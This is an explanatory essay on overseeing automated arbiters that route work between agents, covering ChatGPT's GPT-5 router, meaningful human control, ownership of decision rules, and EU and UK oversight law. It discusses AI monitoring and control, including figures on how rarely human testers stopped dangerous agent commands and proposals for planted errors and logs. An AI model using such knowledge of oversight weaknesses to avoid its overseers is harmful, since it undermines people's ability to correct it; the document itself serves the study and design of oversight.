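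## Overseeing the arbiter

Someone has to decide how many needless refusals are acceptable to prevent one harmful answer, and step in if the arbiter stops meeting that standard. A system has an arbiter because its two agents make mistakes. The arbiter and whoever oversees it can also make mistakes, so by the same reasoning each needs an arbiter of its own, and so on without end.

### What more arbiters can achieve

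In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, exactly one agent was right in 230. If an arbiter picks the right agent in 80 percent of those, it picks the wrong one in 46. Suppose a second arbiter reviews these choices and reverses 60 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the right ones. On average, it corrects 27.6 choices and spoils 18.4, which leaves 36.8 wrong. If more arbiters with the same reversal rates review the choices in turn, and one leaves *e* wrong, the next leaves 0.3 × *e* + 23 on average.

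| Arbiters in the chain | Wrong choices | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.0 | 88.4% |
| 2 | 36.8 | 89.3% |
| 3 | 34.0 | 89.6% |
| Unlimited | 32.9 | 89.7% |
| Oracle | 0 | 93.0% |

About 70 percent of the possible gain comes from the second arbiter. The number of wrong choices never falls below 32.9, because at that level each new arbiter spoils as many choices as it corrects. If the first arbiter had made only 20 wrong choices, the second would have raised the number to 29. These figures are optimistic, because they assume that each arbiter's mistakes are unrelated to those of earlier arbiters. In practice, arbiters often share data and miss the same errors. Ending the regress therefore takes a different kind of check, and there are four main candidates.

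### Four ways to end the regress

The first way to end the regress is to give the last arbiter a question so simple that engineers can prove it always answers correctly. Simplex does this by testing only whether the fallback agent could still rescue the system. Anyone with the training can repeat the proof, so no further arbiter is needed to judge it. But the proof covers only the question the engineers chose. They also chose the safe boundary and the sensors, and a bad choice there can be fatal, as relying on one sensor was in the 737 MAX. Such a test also can't determine which of two agents would write the better letter or read the scan more accurately.

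A person with final authority can deal with situations that no designer foresaw. Courts and employers can ask that person for reasons and hold them responsible, which they cannot do with a program. A person or an institution also has to settle questions that have no technical answer, such as how many false alarms are worth one cancer found. But final authority does not make anyone's judgement more accurate. The testers in Anthropic's study had the power to stop every dangerous command and stopped 13.6 percent of them. The person with final authority is also often one of the two agents, and people judged their own limits poorly when they chose which images to delegate.

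An auditor who looks at outcomes has the advantage of hindsight over every arbiter in the chain. It is easier to see that a patient had cancer two years after the scan than on the day. The auditor can compare the arbiter's results with those of the best single agent without understanding how the arbiter works. But audits find harm only after it has happened. They also miss whatever nobody measures, and they need the random share of cases that shows what the other agent would have done.

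The remaining option is to divide the powers, so that one body sets the goal, another runs the system and a third inspects it. Each body answers to another, which avoids an endless chain of overseers and means that none has to be infallible. The operator cannot count only the flattering results if another body does the counting. The division fails if all three depend on the same employer, or if the inspector sees only the records the operator chooses to share. It also needs a rule for resolving conflicts, to avoid the problem faced by the crew at Überlingen, who had two authorities and no clear order of precedence.

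These methods work on different parts of the problem, so a designer can combine them. For an AI agent with a $500 budget, a person can set the limit, a provable switch can enforce it, and an auditor can check whether the purchases were useful.

### ChatGPT's router

OpenAI set the goal for the router in ChatGPT, ran the router and measured the results. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 as a combination of a fast model, a slower reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, the router based its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed, and any explicit request from the user, such as "think hard about this".

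OpenAI intended GPT-5's router to spare users a long menu of models. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called that menu a "very confusing mess". OpenAI also meant the router to be temporary, and its *GPT-5 system card* announced a plan to merge the fast and reasoning abilities into one model "in the near future".

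OpenAI named three signals for training the router: when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were measurably correct. A switch to the stronger model suggests that the first answer disappointed the user, but free users had no menu for switching, so they could not provide this signal. Preferences favour answers that read well. Correctness is the best of the three, but it can be measured only for questions with a checkable answer. OpenAI presented these signals as examples and did not mention cost, although it pays for the computing behind every answer. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists the router's design among the undisclosed details, so outsiders could not check how much cost mattered.

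### The launch and the return of the menu

In a post that Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman wrote that GPT-5's router had failed for part of its first day, making the model seem "way dumber". He promised to adjust when the router chose the stronger model, make it clearer which model was answering, and make it easier for users to request more thinking manually.

Users could not easily avoid the fault, because OpenAI had withdrawn the older models from its consumer apps at the same time. Willison (2025) reports in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that users complained most often about losing GPT-4o, until then the default for most people. Goldman reports that some users had treated their favourite model as a therapist, friend or romantic partner, and that some suspected OpenAI of deliberately misleading them about what they were getting.

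Even when it worked, the router was inconsistent. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, found GPT-5 "somewhat arbitrary" in deciding what counted as hard. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes his estimate that the router treated one test problem as easy about two-thirds of the time. Someone who asked the same question three times could get two quick answers and one careful one, and might not know why.

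Five days after the launch, OpenAI partly reversed course. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that from 12 August users could choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and that GPT-4o returned for all paying users. The router became one option among several. In early 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, as Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reports.

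### Routing people in distress

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a different use of routing. When a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional subjects, ChatGPT could switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 built for such conversations, even if the user had picked another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages (quoted in Willison, 2025). ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked.

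Here the arbiter overrode the person's choice, whereas an override normally lets the person overrule the arbiter. There is a good case for this, because someone in acute distress may struggle to judge which model will help and may prefer the one that agrees with them. Windows Report's *ChatGPT to Route Sensitive Conversations to Reasoning Models* adds that OpenAI had taken advice from more than 250 physicians. But users who don't know that a switch has happened have no reason to ask about it, so disclosure on request will fail to inform many of those affected.

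Within days, on 3 October, OpenAI announced that it would now send these conversations to its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, instead of the reasoning model. It said it had trained the fast model to respond to signs of distress just as well. A quicker reply may well be better for someone in a crisis. The evidence that the fast model was equally good came from OpenAI's own evaluation, and OpenAI had chosen the goal, the model and the test.

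### Why free users lost the router

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on the free plan and Go, its cheapest subscription, to the reasoning model. From then on, they got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected "Thinking" themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* relays further reasons from a report in WIRED, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* gives its own reasons.

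| Reported reason | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| To "maximize choice" | OpenAI's release notes |
| Free and Go users preferred the standard chat | OpenAI's statement to WIRED, relayed by The Decoder |
| Slow answers reduced the number of daily users | An unnamed source, relayed by The Decoder |
| Reasoning models cost OpenAI more | Commentary by The Decoder and Gizmodo |

The router had certainly increased the use of the expensive model. Three days after the launch, Altman reported that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among subscribers to Plus, the standard paid plan (quoted in Willison, 2025). These are shares of users, not of questions, so a user was counted after a single reasoned answer that day. The figures also come from the first days of a much-publicised launch,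 when many people were trying the new model, so the router was not responsible for the whole increase.

The same figures cast doubt on the explanation about choice. Free users could still select the reasoning model themselves after December, but before the router existed, fewer than 1 in 100 used a reasoning model on a typical day. Removing the router probably returned most of them to the fast model without their choosing it.

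The other reasons could all be true at once. If people leave because answers take minutes, that is some evidence of what they prefer, but it doesn't show that the quick answers were as good. OpenAI's announcement didn't compare accuracy before and after the change.

A user and a company can disagree about an allocation even if both understand it perfectly. Suppose thinking raises the chance of a right answer from 70 to 85 percent, but adds a minute's wait and 2 cents of computing. A user who values a right answer at 50 cents and a minute at 5 cents gains 7.5 − 5 = 2.5 cents on average. The company gets no payment for a free answer, so it loses 2 cents, unless better answers bring back more users than the waiting drives away. A router working as intended would therefore choose thinking if it was trained to serve the user, but might not if it was trained to maximize the company's profit.

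The Decoder also writes that the withdrawal removed the protection for distressed users. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own record, which shows that the company had moved those conversations to the fast model two months earlier and, as of September 2026, still lists switching for safety.

### What remains of the router

Paying users kept the router for another nine months. By mid-2026 they could turn it off in the settings, but ChatGPT did not always show that it had sent a request to the reasoning model when the reasoning was brief, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. In August, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider for the amount of thinking and free users a "Think" button, as its *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* describes. On 14 September 2026, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro as well.

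At the end of October 2026, users of the ordinary chat on these plans chose how much thinking they wanted, a decision the router used to make. Requests to "think harder" had been one of the router's original signals, but OpenAI says they no longer changed the level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* shows that one model, GPT-6 Sol, now covers every level from "Instant" to "Extra High". The planned merger has thus largely happened for paying users.

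ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety, and it may move a user to another model when they reach a usage limit. ChatGPT Business, the plan for companies, also has a setting that adds thinking automatically when "Instant" is selected.

Letting users choose the model removes the conflict over goals, but it again requires them to recognise a hard question before seeing the answer, which is the problem the router was meant to solve. The low use of reasoning models before August 2025 suggests that many people will keep the default, so the company that sets it still chooses the model for most questions.

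### Ability, authority and responsibility

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have spent longer than most working out what makes a person's control real. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term *meaningful human control* to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. The term reached United Nations discussions the following year and has since spread to cars, medicine and hiring. It still has no agreed definition, and critics, including the United States government, have called it too subjective to apply.

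Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, try to make it usable by engineers. They start from two conditions that philosophers had proposed. A system must respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation, and someone who designs or uses it must understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for it. From these they derive four properties, one of which applies directly to arbiters:

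responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody can measure the three on a common scale, so the formula works as two questions about each task. Does the person responsible for the task have the power to control it? Does the person with that power have the information, skill, time and tools to use it well? If either answer is no, the arrangement is faulty.

A radiologist might supervise an arbiter that allocates 400 scans in an eight-hour shift, which leaves an average of at most 72 seconds per scan. The radiologist can reassign any scan, and the hospital holds them responsible for bad allocations. They see which reader got each scan but not how often the software has been wrong on scans of that kind, so they lack both the time and the information to oversee the arbiter properly.

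An override in such hands can do harm. Suppose the arbiter picks the wrong reader in 20 of every 100 cases where the choice matters, and the radiologist reverses 60 percent of the wrong choices and 5 percent of the right ones. This corrects 12 and spoils 4, so the override is useful. If a better arbiter is wrong in only 5 of every 100, the same radiologist corrects 3 and spoils 4.75. The override now makes the allocation worse, although the radiologist is no less skilled than before. To break even, they would have to reverse no more than about 3 percent of the right choices. The better the arbiter becomes, the more selective its supervisor has to be, and the less practice they get at spotting a real mistake. (The override could still be worthwhile if the mistakes it corrects are much more serious than those it causes.)

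To fix this, the hospital can raise the radiologist's ability by showing them the software's record, flagging only the unusual allocations and allowing more time for those. Or it can shift responsibility from the radiologist to whoever chose the arbiter's threshold. It should not keep the radiologist in place so that there is someone to blame. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn against using people as scapegoats in this way, and give the example of a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off the software's recommendations.

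Liu and Xu recommend giving humans more authority as the risk rises. In their scheme, AI may decide routine matters alone, needs supervision for moderately risky ones, and only supports a human decision where lives are at stake. This is appealing as a way to assign responsibility, but in experiments people often did worse with the AI's advice than the AI did alone. If leaving the final decision to a person leads to more deaths, the high stakes are a reason to improve people's ability first rather than simply give them more authority.

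### Who decides when the rule is silent

The power to change the arbiter's rule is separate from the power to override a single allocation, and economists have studied it as a part of ownership. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart start from the fact that no contract can cover every situation. They argue that owning an asset means having the power to decide how it is used in situations the contract doesn't cover, which they call the *residual right of control*.

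An arbiter's rule is incomplete in the same way. A hospital may agree with a supplier on how an arbiter will allocate scans, but not on what happens when the supplier replaces the diagnostic model, when a new scanner shifts all the scores, or when half the radiologists are ill. If the supplier controls the software, it decides what happens in these cases. ChatGPT's users were in this position in August 2025. They were paying for access to a service, not to a particular model, so OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o overnight and they could only complain or cancel.

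The theory also suggests that the right to refuse changes to the arbiter should go to the party whose investment matters most to the result. Suppose a hospital could spend $60,000 on labelling old scans and tuning the arbiter to its own patients, for a benefit worth $100,000. If the supplier can change the arbiter at will, it can threaten to undo this work and demand half the benefit. The hospital would then spend $60,000 to gain $50,000, so it won't do the work. If the hospital can refuse changes, it keeps the full benefit and comes out $40,000 ahead. Where the supplier's research matters more than local tuning, the same argument favours giving the right to the supplier.

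This calculation leaves out patients, who are not parties to the contract. An allocation of rights that suits the hospital and the supplier can still serve patients badly, which is one reason for regulation. A party can also hold a right without being able to use it. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), distinguish the formal right to decide from effective control over decisions, which tends to lie with whoever has the relevant information. A hospital board that can veto any change to the arbiter, but has to ask the supplier whether the change is safe, has the formal right without effective control.

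### The European Union's rules on oversight

The EU's AI Act puts parts of the ability principle into law for high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or bodies, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

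Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Other articles require the system to log events automatically and the organisation to keep the logs for at least six months.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review (2026), these systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, Leaseurope (2026) gives 2 August 2028. The delay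 is 16 months for the first group and 12 for the second. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) stresses that the amendment did not roll back anything already in force. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the Act as applying in part, with full effect in 2028.

Whether an arbiter falls under Article 14 depends on its use. One that decides which job applications a person reads would probably count as part of a high-risk system, while one that picks a model for general chat usually would not. Where the article applies, it requires that a person be able to intervene, but it sets no minimum for how often the interventions must be right. The supervisor of 400 scans could have every control on the list and still make the allocation worse. The article's effect will depend largely on how strictly regulators interpret "effectively" and whether they ask for tests of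 the overseers as well as the software.

### The United Kingdom's rules on handing over a car

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with one kind of arbiter, which decides when a self-driving car returns control to a person. The Act calls that person the *user-in-charge*, meaning someone in the car who could drive it but is not driving. While an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, the user-in-charge cannot be guilty of an offence that arises from how the car drives. They remain responsible for things they can still control, such as insurance and children's seat belts.

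The car can ask for the person back by issuing a *transition demand*, which starts a period in which they must take over. The Act lays down conditions for this:

1. The person must be able to perceive the demand.
2. The period must be long enough for them to prepare and take control.
3. The car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime.
4. The car must be able to deal safely with a person who does not respond.

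The immunity ends when the driver takes control or the period runs out, whichever comes first. The conditions are therefore meant to ensure that drivers are able to take over before they become responsible. If a driver needs eight seconds to understand the traffic, a five-second period would make them responsible too early. The fourth condition also provides a fallback agent in case the driver is asleep or ill.

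A company, called the *authorised self-driving entity*, is responsible for how the car drives itself. The Act also separates the three powers. The government sets the safety standard, which must be at least that of careful and competent human drivers. The company runs the system, and inspectors investigate accidents to learn from them, not to assign blame.

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of it needs detailed regulations before it can operate. As of June 2025, the government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, with pilots of self-driving taxi and bus services from spring 2026. On that timetable, the owner of a private car cannot yet rely on the immunity, and a person using today's driver-assistance features is still legally the driver.

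The British approach has an advantage over a general duty of human oversight because it removes responsibility from a person who is not in control. The European approach covers far more kinds of decision, and most of them have no clear moment of handover when a law could transfer responsibility.

### What an overseer needs

An overseer has to know which agent acted. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 AI agent systems and argue that regulators should require certain user-interface features, including a visible record of the agent's actions. Companies often provide such features voluntarily, but may drop them for convenience or after a test shows that users click more without them. Even ChatGPT's documentation was unclear about which model free users got. At the end of October 2026, OpenAI's release notes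 listed GPT-6 Luna, while its help page listed GPT-5.6 Luna.

Telling users which model answered can change how they respond. If a label shows that a cheap model answered, users may ask again without reading the answer, and a router that learns from repeated requests will then count this as a failure by the cheap model. Showing the label only after the user has judged the answer reduces this problem, and the log can still hold the full record.

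For each allocation, that log should contain:

- the time, the agent chosen and the agents available
- the arbiter's estimate for each agent, with the threshold and the version of the rule
- the probability of the choice, if chance played a part
- any override, with the name of the person who made it
- the outcome, once someone knows it

The log needs to include the version of the rule so that an auditor can tell whether the rule was always bad or was good until somebody recently changed it. It also needs the probability, because the corrections for missing results do not work without it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also ask that an investigator be able to trace any outcome back to the human decisions that led to it. Access to the log needs limits too, because its contents can be sensitive. For example, a record that ChatGPT rerouted someone's messages because of signs of distress is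 effectively a note about that person's mental health.

An override has to work in time and take effect. Feng and colleagues distinguish interrupting an agent from taking over its task, and point out that both depend on what happens to actions already under way. A person who stops an agent halfway through moving a database may be left with two incomplete copies, so the system has to finish the step, undo it or explain how to continue. An organisation can test its overseers by planting bad allocations among the real ones, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. If nobody has used an override in 10,000 allocations, a few planted errors would show whether the arbiter is excellent or the overseer has stopped looking.

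Finally, a named person or company that chose the threshold and can change it has to answer for the rule and explain its failures. The person on duty is seldom the right choice. A night-shift radiologist can answer for a scan they read, but not for a threshold that a committee set and a supplier programmed. Whoever holds the residual right of control should be responsible, because a party that can change the rule but does not answer for it has little reason to fix it.
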